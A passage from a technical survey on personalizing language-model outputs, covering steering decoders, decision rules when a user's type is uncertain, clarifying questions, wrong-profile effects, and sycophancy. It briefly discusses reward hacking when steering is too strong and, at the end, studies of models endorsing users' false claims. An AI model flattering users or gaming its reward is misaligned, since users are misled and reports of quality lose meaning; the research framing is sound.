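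Entesari and colleagues compared MISVO with best-of-N at the same number of samples, 256 for two smaller models and 1,024 for two larger ones. On prompts from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, MISVO's best response scored 0.4 to 1.0 points above a baseline of 9 to 10. AISP, an earlier method that also steers the last hidden state, beat MISVO on one of the four models. On programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed, MISVO raised the pass rate from 70.3 to 73.9 percent on one model and from 73.9 to 76.1 percent on another, and tied with best-of-N on a third.

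In a test on 100 prompts, the penalty lowered MISVO's measured KL divergence from 162 to 48, as intended, and raised its reward from 9.31 to 9.60. A penalty on the vectors' length kept the divergence to about 1, but the reward of 8.39 was lower than best-of-256's 8.89.

None of these rewards depended on the user. MISVO only needs a score for each finished response, so it could use a type-conditioned reward unchanged, but nobody has shown that the gains carry over. On the preference prompts, the same reward model both guided the search and graded the result. The programming results are better evidence because running the tests gives an objective answer.

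### How hard to steer

Every method has a setting for steering strength, and setting it too high risks reward hacking, as in training. Qu and colleagues varied the weight on T-POP's learned reward from 0 to 5 and had a separate reward model grade the responses. For all three language models, scores rose sharply at 0.1, peaked at 1 and declined at 2 and 5.

That value of 1 doesn't transfer to other decoders, because T-POP's formula adds the reward to the token's probability rather than to its logarithm. A token with a probability of one in ten therefore has an advantage of only 0.1 over a token with a probability of one in a million, compared with 11.5 on the logarithmic scale. As a result, T-POP relies mainly on its list of 40 candidate tokens to exclude unlikely ones. Lengthening the list to 80 lowered the score from 0.656 to 0.633.

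Developers can't tell from the reward that guides the decoder when the steering has become too strong. Wang, Lin and colleagues ran ARGS at four strengths from 0.5 to 2. The guiding reward rose with the strength, but at the higher settings GPT-4 rated the steered response at least as good as the unsteered one less than 40 percent of the time. Best-of-N has the same weakness. In the earlier example, the reward model overrates one-word answers, which the reference model gives 1 percent of the time. Best-of-4 would return a one-word answer 4 percent of the time, and best-of-64 would return one 47 percent of the time. Developers should set the strength with a judge that isn't used for steering.

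Wang, Lin and colleagues also ask whether the decoder should receive the user's true reward. In their example, a base model gives a politically slanted response 90 percent of the time and a neutral one 10 percent. The user values the slanted response at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With β at 1, the decoder gives the neutral response only 23 percent of the time, for an average value of 1.23, because the KL penalty preserves much of the base model's bias. If the developer gives the decoder scores of 0 and 3 instead, the neutral response appears 69 percent of the time and the average value to the user rises to 1.69.

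They treat this as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to a move and the other then responds. The developer commits to a reward between 0 and a limit B, and the decoder responds with the optimal policy for that reward. The best reward to commit to is B for every response the user values above a threshold and 0 for every response below it. The threshold equals the average value the user ends up with.

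In the toy case with B = 2 and β = 0.5, the best reward function for type A assigns 2 to S and 0 to M and D. The policy then chooses S 96 percent of the time, which raises type A's expected reward from 1.84 to 1.96. The threshold is also 1.96, so M, at 1.5, falls below it.

However, the KL divergence rises from 0.45 to 0.92. Using the true scores and lowering β to 0.21 would give the same expected reward with a divergence of only 0.80, because the exact solution always has the smallest divergence for the expected reward it reaches. In the two-response example, scores of 0 and 3 are the true scores at three times the strength. Shaping is therefore useful when the strength is fixed for all prompts, because the threshold adapts the steering to what the base model tends to write for each prompt. The limit B also limits the influence of extreme scores.

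In practice, the method estimates the threshold from about 10 of the base model's responses or candidate tokens and replaces the sharp cutoff with a smooth curve. It raised the average reward in all six combinations of model, dataset and decoder, for example from 3.23 to 3.33 with ARGS on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 judged the method's responses at least as good as those of ordinary steering 67 percent of the time. Because this figure includes ties, two equally good methods would score above 50 percent, so 67 percent overstates the method's advantage.

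### Latency, memory and access

| Method | Time per request | Extra memory | Access to the main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N responses, plus scoring | A reward model | Text only |
| Ranker choosing among N | N responses, with almost free scoring | 1 to 30 million parameters | Hidden states |
| Ranker guiding one response | One response, plus small corrections | 1 to 30 million parameters | Hidden states and output layer |
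| PAD | Two to three times normal | About 17 GB | Next-token probabilities |
| T-POP | 0.18 seconds per token | An embedding model and a small network | Next-token probabilities |
| CoSteer | Two small-model predictions and a network exchange per token | A small model on the user's device | Next-token probabilities |
| MISVO | 256 to 1,024 responses, plus optimization | More than best-of-N | Hidden states and output layer |

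The choice of method often depends on how much access the developer has to the model. If a commercial model returns only text, the developer can use best-of-N but none of the other methods. CoSteer is designed for cloud models, but the provider must send probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every token. Where that is possible, CoSteer protects the user's profile and also saves computation. Putting 1,000 tokens of personal context into the large model's prompt instead takes about 3.3 times as much computation.

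For methods that score tokens, the delay depends largely on the number of candidates. ARGS runs a full reward model on every candidate at every step, and in one test a response took 30 seconds with 10 candidates and 55 seconds with 20. Best-of-N can generate its responses in parallel if there is enough hardware, but the user sees nothing until the last one is finished and scored. A decoder that steers token by token can show the text as it is generated, which may matter more in a chat than the total time.

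## Choosing a response when the type is uncertain

After a few choices, the type posterior often still puts substantial weight on more than one type, but the system has to respond. Choosing how is a decision problem, and the best response depends on how bad a wrong guess would be.

### The cost of a wrong guess

In the toy case with β at 0.5, the policy optimized for type A scores 1.84 with type A and 0.42 with type B, while a policy optimized for the average of the two rewards scores 1.29 with either. Guessing the type therefore beats averaging only if the guess is right more than about 61 percent of the time. At even odds, guessing scores 1.13 on average, less than the unsteered reference model's 1.17.

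Stronger steering increases the loss from guessing the type wrong. The table adds best-of-N and the limit in which the system always returns the top-scoring response. The last column gives the accuracy at which guessing the type and averaging over types give the same reward.

| Method | Right type | Wrong type | Averaged reward | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 1.61 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 63% |
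| Exact policy, β = 0.5 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 1.29 | 61% |
| Best-of-4 | 1.88 | 0.30 | 1.40 | 70% |
| Always the top response | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.50 | 75% |

Going from best-of-2 to best-of-4 adds 0.27 when the guess is right and subtracts 0.42 when it is wrong. The exact policy has the lowest break-even point because it depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Averaging shrinks those gaps, so the averaged policy stays closer to the reference at the same β. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, so it pushes as strongly toward M as toward S.

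These figures exclude the KL penalty. Including it raises the break-even accuracy for the exact policy from 61 to 73 percent, because the policy for a single type diverges further from the reference model.

### Five rules

A system that is unsure of the type has five main options:

1. Act on the likeliest type, as if it were certain.
2. Sample a type from the posterior and act on that.
3. Average the reward over the posterior and optimize the average.
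4. Guard against the worst plausible type, by choosing the policy whose worst-off plausible type does best.
5. Ask the user a question first.

The table shows the expected reward of each rule when both types are equally likely and after the user has picked S over D once, which makes type A 88 percent likely. The figures in parentheses are the expected rewards minus the KL penalty. For the rule of asking the user, we assume that the answer is truthful and settles the type, and that asking does not reduce the reward.

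| Rule | Even odds | A at 88 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest type | 1.13 (0.91) | 1.67 (1.45) |
| Sampled type | 1.13 (1.13) | 1.54 (1.43) |
| Average reward | 1.29 (1.23) | 1.62 (1.46) |
| Worst plausible type | 1.29 (1.23) | 1.29 (1.23) |
| Ask | 1.84 (1.61) | 1.84 (1.61) |

Among the rules that respond immediately, averaging has the highest penalized reward in both columns. At 88 percent, acting on the most likely type gets slightly more raw reward, but only by moving further from the reference model. With a lower β, averaging would get at least as much raw reward at the same divergence.

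The fourth rule ignores how likely each plausible type is. Because A and B mirror each other, the cautious policy is the even-odds policy whatever the posterior, as long as both types are plausible. The developer also has to set the cutoff for "plausible". If it is 5 percent, type B still counts after one choice of S over D, when its probability is 12 percent, but not after two, when its probability is 2 percent. The system then switches directly from the even-odds policy to A's policy.

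### Why the average reward is optimal

Suppose the system gives one response and then the interaction ends. Write p(z) for the posterior. The system doesn't know z, so it has to use the same policy π for every type, and its expected penalized reward is

Σ_z p(z) · { E_π[r(x, y, z)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) }.

The KL term doesn't depend on z, and the probabilities sum to one, so it comes out of the sum unchanged. The expected reward is linear in r, so the sum over types can move inside it:

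E_π[r̄(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where r̄(x, y) = Σ_z p(z) · r(x, y, z).

This is the problem from the first section with r̄ as the reward, so the best policy is π̄ = π_ref · exp(r̄/β) / Z, and any other policy π falls short of it by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π̄). At even odds, A's policy has a KL divergence of 0.64 from π̄. With β = 0.5, this gives the shortfall of 0.32 in the table.

Averaging rewards across types multiplies their best policies together, each raised to the power of that type's probability, so a response that one plausible type dislikes loses most of its probability. Sampling a type and using its best policy averages the policies instead. When the types are equally likely, averaging rewards gives M 58 percent of the time. Sampling a type gives M 27 percent of the time and S and D 37 percent each, which is close to the reference model.

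Variational preference learning follows the second rule, because it draws z at random from the encoder's distribution. This may be a sensible way to explore if the user's reactions are used to update the estimate, but for a single response it can never do better than averaging.

### Averaging the type is a different operation

Averaging the reward requires scoring each response under every plausible type. Averaging z first and scoring each response once takes less computation, but it gives the same result for every posterior only if the reward is linear in z (apart from a constant). The rewards in LoRe and PReF are linear in their weights, so a system can average a user's possible weights and get the same result as averaging the reward. In the toy case, weights of (0.88, 0.12) give exactly the posterior-average reward.

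Variational Reward Factorization is a less obvious case because its reward is linear in the weights, but Lee and colleagues compute the weights from a latent distribution with a softmax, which is not linear. Suppose type A is at 1 and type B is at −1, as before, with equal spreads and a temperature of 1. If the user is A with probability 0.88, the average location is 0.76. The softmax turns that average into a weight of 95 percent on A's reward, which is higher than the system's own 88 percent posterior for A. Computing the weights at each location first and then averaging them gives 87 percent.

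With a neural reward, the point halfway between two types could represent a third kind of user or no one in the training data. It is safer to draw about two dozen values of z, score each response under all of them, and average the scores. This adds little computation if the network processes the text once and introduces z only in its last layers.

### Guarding against a bad reaction

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) introduced a way to be cautious without knowing the types. Its reward model outputs a distribution of scores for each response. The spread represents *hidden context*, which is anything that affected people's choices but isn't in the model's input, such as who was choosing. More data wouldn't remove this spread, because it reflects real disagreement.

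One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and fits them to comparisons with

P(y₁ over y₂) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible scores. A risk-averse system then ranks responses by a low quantile of the distribution instead of the mean.

In the toy case, S scores 2 for type A and 0 for type B, D scores the reverse, and M scores 1.5 for both. At even odds, the 1 percent quantiles are 0 for S and D and 1.5 for M, so the policy optimized against them gives M 91 percent of the time. Both types receive 1.45, which is more than under the averaged policy, but the KL divergence rises from 0.12 to 0.73 and the penalized reward falls from 1.23 to 1.09. Using quantiles is harsher than the fourth rule because it takes the worst type separately for each response. If the system learned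 from the user's choices, the quantile for S would stay at 0 until type B's probability fell below 1 percent, which would take three choices of S over D.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on HH-RLHF, in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on *jailbreak* prompts, which are written to trick a model into misbehaving.

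| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, all data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, 1 percent quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of scores, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed set of scores, 1 percent quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

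Caution more than halved the last model's error rate without reducing helpfulness. However, the two hidden "types" were labeling instructions, and the experiment scored existing responses without training a policy. Caution is also easiest to justify for harmful answers, where one group's objection should arguably outweigh another's approval. When the disagreement is over length, a 1 percent quantile gives an unlikely type a great deal of influence over which response is chosen.

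The method can't personalize. In the toy case, S and D have the same distribution of scores, and the output doesn't show that the users who like one dislike the other. A type-conditioned reward contains that information, and a developer can also compute the same quantiles from it by scoring each response under many draws from the posterior.

### What a question is worth

The fifth rule is to ask. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use the standard formula from decision theory. Let V(p) be the expected reward of the best response under posterior p. A question q is worth

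Σ_a P(a) · V(p_a) − V(p),

where a runs over the possible answers and p_a is the posterior after answer a. The system should ask if this exceeds the cost of the question to the user, measured in the same units as the reward.

At even odds, an answer that settles the type raises the expected reward from 1.29 to 1.84, a gain of 0.55 (or 0.39 after the KL penalty). Real answers are noisier. Asking the user to choose between S and D leaves the system 88 percent sure of the type, and optimizing the average reward then yields 1.62, a gain of 0.33. A second such question adds only 0.07. If each question annoys the user by the equivalent of 0.1 points of reward, the system should ask once and then respond.

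For each response, the in-between user from the first section gives the same score as the average reward when the user is equally likely to be type A or type B. The best single response is therefore the same in both cases. Asking a question first can raise the expected reward by up to 0.55 when A and B are equally likely, but it adds nothing with the in-between user, whose type is already known.

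Information gain is a poor guide to whether a question is worth asking. A question that perfectly separates type A from type B yields a full bit, but it has no value for the next response if the prompt asks for the capital of France and both types want the same one-word reply.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, give a short proof that, leaving aside the burden of asking, a question can't lower the expected reward if the system updates its beliefs correctly and picks the best response afterwards. For any fixed policy, the expected reward is a straight line in the probability of type A. V is the highest of these lines at each point, so it is convex. An answer can move the posterior up or down, but the average posterior over the possible answers equals the prior. Because V is convex, its average over those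 posteriors is at least its value at the prior. The system gains nothing from asking if its response doesn't depend on the answer.

Current models often fail to meet these conditions. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose et al., 2025) tested 21 models that could ask a simulated user up to five questions. The models asked 1.42 on average, and 29 percent of their attempts to personalize suited the user worse than a generic answer.

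### Evidence on asking and averaging

Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) directly compare asking with averaging in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*. Each simulated user cared about two to four of about 15 features of an answer, such as humor or formal definitions. The table shows how much of the possible gain over a generic answer each method achieved, where 100 percent is the gain from knowing the user's preferences completely.

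| Method | Questions | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | 5 | 22% | 29% | 31% | 18% |
| Language model trained with GRPO | 5 | 71% | 76% | 71% | 55% |
| Population-average preferences | 0 | 73% | 74% | 82% | 72% |
| CAPE, their Bayesian method | 5 | 77% | 80% | 87% | 78% |

CAPE learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences go together, updates a posterior after each answer, and asks the question it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. With five questions, it scored only 4 to 6 points higher than the population average did with none. That is a small gain for interrupting the user five times, and it makes the third rule a hard baseline to beat. The population average also used those profiles, an advantage the prompted model lacked. It probably also helped that most users were indifferent to most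 features, so their preferences conflicted less than those of A and B.

Many systems ask questions until their confidence passes a fixed threshold. The break-even accuracies above suggest that this is fragile because the right threshold depends on the stakes. Dong and colleagues compared thresholds with the value formula in guessing games that mixed animals, worth 1 point, with medical diagnoses, worth 10. With Gemini-2.5-Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, the formula scored 5.01 and the best tuned alternative scored 3.65. The best alternative changed with the penalty, from a confidence threshold of 0.9 to always asking five questions to a confidence threshold of 0.5.

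The formula lost at the highest penalties for asking. At a penalty of 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, when never asking would have scored 0. A system that correctly judged the value of its questions should expect to do no worse than if it never asked, so the model evidently overestimated how much it would learn. The formula depends on accurate probabilities, and here they were a language model's statements of its own beliefs.

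REVOIR, a system by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, applies the same idea to hidden household preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of a simulated user's preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also scored about 6 points higher than a system that always asked, so part of its advantage must come from using the answers better.

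In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on simulated users to ask about details missing from an image request, and rewarded it for the share of those details it recovered. Then 76 people tried to reproduce a target picture, answering as many questions as they liked. With the trained model, they answered 2.81 questions per picture instead of 4.90, and the results were closer to the target. Each round took 440 seconds instead of 534, but the dialogues were longer, at 267 words instead of 195. A fixed penalty per question would not account for that extra reading and writing. The participants also had a fixed target in front of them, whereas someone asked about their tastes may not have settled them yet.

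People seem to weigh the same things when they decide whether to ask. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that they ask when their best available action has a large expected loss compared with what they could do with full information. That expected loss is the value of a perfect answer, so it is also 0.55 in the toy case.

### Objections to the average

The proof assumes that a point means the same for every type. If learned rewards differ in scale between users, as Poddar and colleagues found, the average gives more weight to users whose rewards have a larger scale. If type B's scores were twice as large, the averaged policy at even odds would give D 36 percent of the time and S 5 percent, instead of 21 percent each. Adding 10 points to all of B's scores would leave the averaged policy unchanged, but the fourth rule would treat A as the worse-off type whatever the response, and so adopt A's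 policy.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, but the information matters a great deal to the poorer minority. A system that acts on the most likely type omits the information, while one that averages true benefits across types includes it. However, the paper proves that if comparisons record only which option each person prefers, with the type hidden, no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit, even from unlimited data. Knowing the types wouldn't fix this, because the choices still wouldn't show how much anyone cares. A developer who averages rewards is therefore adding a judgment about how to weigh one type's rewards against another's.

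A second objection is that a compromise may please nobody, but averaging the reward doesn't force a compromise. If M scored only 0.5 with both types, the averaged policy would give S and D 42 percent each and M 16 percent. The objection is stronger against averaging z, which can produce a middling answer that no plausible user wants. It also applies when satisfaction has a threshold. If users abandon any assistant whose answers score below 1.8, M would lose both types of user, and the system should gamble on S or D. The problem in that case is the scores, which should measure whether the user stays.

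The third objection, that most conversations continue after the first response, is the most damaging to the proof. A user who dislikes the response can complain, so responding can reveal the user's type just as asking a question can. Suppose a question carries a penalty c and always settles the type, while a wrong guess carries a penalty k for the delay and annoyance before the user corrects it. Guessing first is better whenever the probability of a wrong guess times k is less than c. At even odds, this means guessing is better when k is less than twice c. Mistakes that nobody can undo, such as sending the wrong email, make k very large.

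REVOIR takes possible corrections into account. On ambiguous factual questions with Llama-3.1-8B, it asked up to 5.6 questions and scored 0.55 for correctness when its answer ended the conversation. When simulated users could correct it, it scored 0.56 to 0.57 with 2 to 4 questions and corrections in total. A variant based on information gain needed 6.9 questions and corrections to reach 0.58. However, REVOIR looks only one step ahead, so it can undervalue a question that mainly helps it ask a better one later.

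### Training a policy to fall back

All of these rules apply at answer time, but developers can also train the policy to give an ordinary answer when it has too little information. Models don't do this reliably by default. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) tested whether models could ignore a stored preference that was irrelevant to the request. In one setting, people did so 86 percent of the time and language models only 6 to 38 percent, and the more capable base models did worse.

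Amirizaniani, Salemi and Zamani (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context*, train with an unpersonalized baseline. Their policy can search a user's past questions before it answers, or skip the search. For each training question, the reference model also writes an answer without any personal information, and its reward r₀ enters the GRPO advantage:

A = (R − r₀ − μ_G) / σ_G,

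where μ_G and σ_G describe the rewards of the personalized answers. The aim is for the policy to search only when doing so beats the generic answer.

The formula as printed doesn't achieve this. Suppose two personalized answers receive rewards of 0.7 and 0.5 and the generic one receives 0.4. The group's mean is 0.6 and its spread is 0.1, so the advantages are −3 and −5, although both answers beat the baseline. Because r₀ is the same for the whole group, it shifts every advantage equally, and these shifts nearly cancel over many groups, as they do in Personalized GRPO. The policy can instead learn to fall back if searched and unsearched answers are compared within the same group.

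Including the baseline still raised the average score in the experiments, from 0.439 to 0.481 with Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.474 to 0.526 with Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.446 to 0.495 with Gemma3-4B. A language model graded the answers against criteria specific to each user. It is unclear why the baseline helped, and the gains alone don't show that the policy learned when to leave out personal information.

For a type-conditioned reward, the linearity proof suggests a simpler training method. The training loop described earlier always gives the policy the same z that the reward uses, so the policy never learns what to do when z is uncertain. Developers could instead draw a true type, simulate a few choices by a user of that type, show the policy only those choices, and score its response with the true type's reward. Among simulated users who picked S over D once, 88 percent are type A and 12 percent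 are type B, so the policy's expected reward for these users is the posterior average. With enough training, it would give them S 61 percent of the time, M 36 percent and D 3 percent, and it would give M 58 percent of the time to users who had made no choices. The policy would learn to hedge without computing a posterior, but how well it hedged for real users would depend on how closely the simulated choices matched theirs.

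## What a wrong type does to users

In the toy case, a type-A user who receives type B's policy gets an expected reward of 0.42 instead of 1.84. A real user can get the wrong type because they answered carelessly, their tastes change with the subject, or the system loaded somebody else's profile. Even a correct type can do harm if it is irrelevant to the request or if the user wants to hear that a false belief is true.

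No published experiment seems to have trained a language model against a type-conditioned reward, given it the wrong type, and measured what users received. The existing evidence is less direct. Some experiments corrupt the answers a reward model uses to infer the type, and others put a wrong or unhelpful profile in a language model's prompt.

### Mistaken answers

Poddar and colleagues trained variational preference learning as usual and then reversed some of each user's answers before giving them to the encoder. With 25 percent of the answers reversed, the reward model was still more accurate than the baselines. With 50 percent reversed, it was only as accurate as a single reward for everyone. Longer lists of answers made it more accurate even when many of them were wrong.

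The toy case behaves the same way. A type-A user picks S over D 88 percent of the time, so if a quarter of all answers are reversed, the system records S 69 percent of the time. The errors then average out over several questions. If half are reversed, the system records S 50 percent of the time whatever the user's type, so more questions don't help.

Poddar and colleagues conclude that their method does no worse than an ordinary single reward when it has no information about the user. This is true of accuracy, but on their UltraFeedback data the single reward is little better than chance, so guessing the type at random would do about as well.

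A policy that relies on bad answers can do worse than one that ignores them. Suppose the user answers one question about S and D, and the system optimizes the average reward without accounting for reversed answers. The user's expected reward is 1.62 if no answers are reversed, 1.40 if a quarter are, and 1.18 if half are. It would be 1.29 if the system asked nothing.

Even honest answers can fail to reveal a user's type. In a simulated kitchen, some users sorted objects by material and others by function, and a robot had to work out which method a user followed by asking where a few objects were kept. The robot was more accurate when it asked about more objects. Poddar and colleagues explain that both kinds of user keep some objects in the same place, so the answers to a few questions may not distinguish them.

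Qu and colleagues tested how wrong answers affect generated text. GPT-4o played the user for 100 rounds of T-POP, which learns a reward from the user's picks. The researchers reversed some of the picks, and a separate reward model then scored the responses.

| Picks reversed, out of 100 | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.656 |
| 17 | 0.651 |
| 37 | 0.649 |
| 49 | 0.610 |
| 68 | 0.553 |
| 89 | 0.493 |
| Untrained reward | 0.451 |

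This apparent robustness is suspicious because reversing 49 of 100 picks destroys nearly all the information about what the user likes, yet T-POP kept 78 percent of its gain over an untrained reward. With 89 picks reversed, T-POP should have learned the opposite preference and scored below the untrained reward, but it scored higher. So part of the gain must come from something other than the user's preferences, perhaps a general effect of this kind of steering on the score.

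The timing of the errors made little difference. When Qu and colleagues concentrated 21 reversals in the first, middle or last third of the rounds, the scores were 0.645, 0.643 and 0.656. They infer that consistent answers matter most in the early and middle rounds. This is plausible, since early picks also influence which responses the user sees later, but a difference of about 0.01 is weak evidence for it.

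Both tests reverse answers at random, which is the easiest kind of error to recover from. People probably make systematic errors too. A type-A user might pick the detailed response in a survey because it looks more careful, but still want short answers in daily use. After three such picks, the system would assign a probability of more than 99 percent to the user being type B, and further questions of the same kind would raise it.

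### Preferences that change with the subject

A user can answer every question accurately and still not fit any single type. *EXACT* calls this a *contextual preference shift*. In one of its examples, a person preferred a plain factual summary of a post about wedding invitations but a fuller narrative for a post about an insurance claim. In another, a person wanted numbered steps for lasagne and flowing prose for advice on last-minute studying.

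Such pairs are weak evidence by themselves, because each preference rests on one choice between two responses that also differ in content, and people choose inconsistently. In the toy case, a type-A user who compares S and D twice gives contradictory answers 21 percent of the time, even though their taste hasn't changed.

If the shift is real, though, assigning the user a single type works badly. Suppose a user is type A for recipes and type B for questions about work, and has picked S over D six times for recipes and D over S twice for work. A system that pools these answers gives type A a probability of 99.97 percent. The user then gets 1.84 on recipes and 0.42 on work, and more answers in the same proportions won't fix the low result on work.

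EXACT keeps the subjects apart. It starts from a list of 42 attributes, such as concise, formal and humorous. For each of the user's past comparisons, it looks for the three attributes A that maximize

log π(preferred response | x, A) − log π(rejected response | x, A),

where π is the fixed language model and A is added to the prompt as a list of words. It finds them greedily, adding the most helpful attribute each time. When a new request arrives, EXACT finds the most similar past prompt and adds that prompt's attributes to the new one.

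The paper's formal argument represents each prompt as a point, equal to the center of its subject plus random noise. Let μ_j be the center of the current subject and μ̄ the average center over the user's whole history of m prompts. Estimating μ_j by the average of all past prompts has an expected squared error of

‖μ̄ − μ_j‖² + V/m,

where V is the average variance within a subject. More history shrinks the second term but not the first. Finding the nearest subject and averaging only its n_j prompts has an error of at most

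dσ²/n_j + 4δr²,

where d is the number of dimensions, σ measures the noise, δ is a bound on the chance of picking the wrong subject and r is the smallest distance between subjects. The first term vanishes as the user asks more about that subject. The second is small if the subjects are far enough apart to tell them from each other, although the proof treats r as if it also limited the largest distance between subjects.

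The theorem concerns prompts, not preferences. It shows that a system can recognize a request's subject, which helps only if the user's tastes are stable within a subject and differ between subjects. It also covers an average over many prompts, whereas EXACT relies on the single most similar one. Relying on one prompt wastes data when a user's tastes never change. Eight answers from a steady type-A user would normally identify the type and earn 1.84, while one answer earns 1.62.

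The experiments used three samples of ten users from each of two datasets, PRISM and a set of human judgments of summaries. The table shows the share of held-out comparisons that each method ordered correctly. Drift, an earlier method, gives every user one fixed set of attribute weights.

| Data | Model | History in prompt | Drift | Reward fitted to one user | EXACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Llama-3.1-8B | 57.2% | 59.0% | 54.8% | 66.6% |
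| PRISM | Gemma-2-9B | 59.3% | 61.3% | 58.9% | 65.9% |
| PRISM | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.8% | 56.2% | 49.6% | 66.4% |
| Summaries | Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5% | 58.7% | 54.2% | 65.1% |
| Summaries | Gemma-2-9B | 63.6% | 58.2% | 54.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.0% | 55.6% | 60.8% | 60.3% |

EXACT beat Drift by 5 to 10 points, but the two methods differ in more than how they treat subjects. In a cleaner comparison, EXACT used one fixed set of attributes for all of a user's requests. On the summaries data, this lowered accuracy from 65.1 to 57.4 percent with Llama, from 66.0 to 57.2 with Gemma and from 60.8 to 54.2 with Qwen.

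There are two reasons to discount that gap. First, the fixed set was the one with the highest score on the training data, and if that means the highest score on a single comparison, nobody fitted it to the user's whole history. Second, the experimenters split comparisons at random, and PRISM can contain several comparisons of responses to the same prompt, so a test prompt may already be in the user's history. One user's ten test prompts matched only two of the eight stored ones, which is what repeated prompts would produce. Retrieval is easy when a prompt repeats, so a better test would hold out whole subjects.

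EXACT uses no learned reward, but a learned reward faces the same problem. In principle, a type-conditioned reward can handle preferences that shift between topics, because it takes the prompt as an input and a type could be "short recipes, detailed answers about work." But the training data would have to include enough people with that pattern, and the new user's answers would have to reveal it. If all the questions in the first session are about cooking, the estimate of what the user wants for work is a guess based on what other cooks like.

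### Someone else's profile

A system can also load the wrong person's data, for example when a family shares an account. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, measured the effect of such a swap on six tasks, including rating products, tagging films and writing headlines in the user's style. Their method adds a few of the user's past records to the prompt of a fixed language model, stopping when more would not help. They then replaced these records with other people's. The quality index combines the six tasks and sets the user's own profile to 100. The last column shows how much the profile raised the log-probability of the user's actual answer, compared with no profile.

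| Profile in the prompt | Quality | Gain per token |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 100.0 | 0.041 |
| Similar records from other users | 99.1 | 0.024 |
| Random records from other users | 98.5 | 0.012 |
| Another user's whole profile | 98.0 | 0.005 |

Replacing the user's records with similar ones from strangers lowered quality by less than 1 percent. This is weak evidence that mistakes are harmless, because the profile itself added little. Even the right profile made each token of the user's answer only about 4 percent more likely, and similar records from strangers supplied 59 percent of that gain. Most of the benefit evidently came from having worked examples of the task, such as headlines, which anyone's records can provide. Another person's whole profile kept only 12 percent of the gain.

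The drop to 99.1 may also understate the effect. Liu and colleagues define the matched swap for one record at a time, with the rest of the profile unchanged, so some of the user's own records may have remained. These scores don't seem to be on the same scale as the 96.2 they report for no profile, since the same retrieval method with five records scores 98.7 in one table and 92.2 in another.

With a type-conditioned reward, a z inferred from a stranger's choices contains only an estimate of what the user likes, with no examples of the task that could still help if the type is wrong. The harm from using a stranger's z in place of the user's own depends on how much the two people disagree, so it is large between A and B and absent between two users of the same type.

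### The right profile on the wrong request

Liu and colleagues also counted how often a user's own records made the output worse than it was with no profile. In this test, the system used a fixed number of records, chosen for their similarity to the request.

| Records in the prompt | Quality | Worse than no profile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.2 | 0% |
| 1 | 97.6 | 13.2% |
| 3 | 98.5 | 18.6% |
| 5 | 98.7 | 23.2% |
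| 10 | 97.9 | 31.7% |

Average quality was highest with five records, but nearly a quarter of outputs got worse. Developers who look only at the average would miss this. When the experimenters forced their method to add three more records after the point where it would have stopped, 36 percent of outputs got worse.

Some of this harm is specific to prompts, because extra text can distract a model or contradict itself. A reward adds no text, but it can still apply a correct type to a request it doesn't fit. Suppose a type-A user, who normally likes short answers, asks how to take a new medicine and needs the details. If the true scores for that request are the same as B's, the user gets 0.42, the same as if the system had mistaken the type.

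The reward model avoids this only if it has learned which prompts make a preference irrelevant. Its training data would have to include comparisons in which people who like brevity choose the longer answer because the subject requires it. UltraFeedback-P contains no such exceptions because each simulated user judges every response by the same quality.

### A preference that should not be served

Acting on a user's type can be wrong even when the type is relevant and the system infers it correctly. A user who believes something false may prefer a response that agrees. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, define *sycophancy* as endorsing, or failing to challenge, a claim that calls for correction. They built a test of 3,298 messages from synthetic users and had a language model grade the replies. The grader matched the majority of three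 human raters on 92 percent of a validation set.

They first looked for sycophancy in the human choices from which rewards are learned. In HH-RLHF, the chosen response was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5 percent of the time and less agreeable 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Much of this is harmless, because the user was often right. But for false claims about morals or other people, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so the gap depends heavily on who is choosing and what they were asked to do.

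The preference for agreement was stronger when the user seemed unwilling to hear criticism. A single reward model averages such users with everyone else. A type-conditioned one could instead learn "wants agreement" as a type and reward agreement for those users, though nobody has tested this yet.

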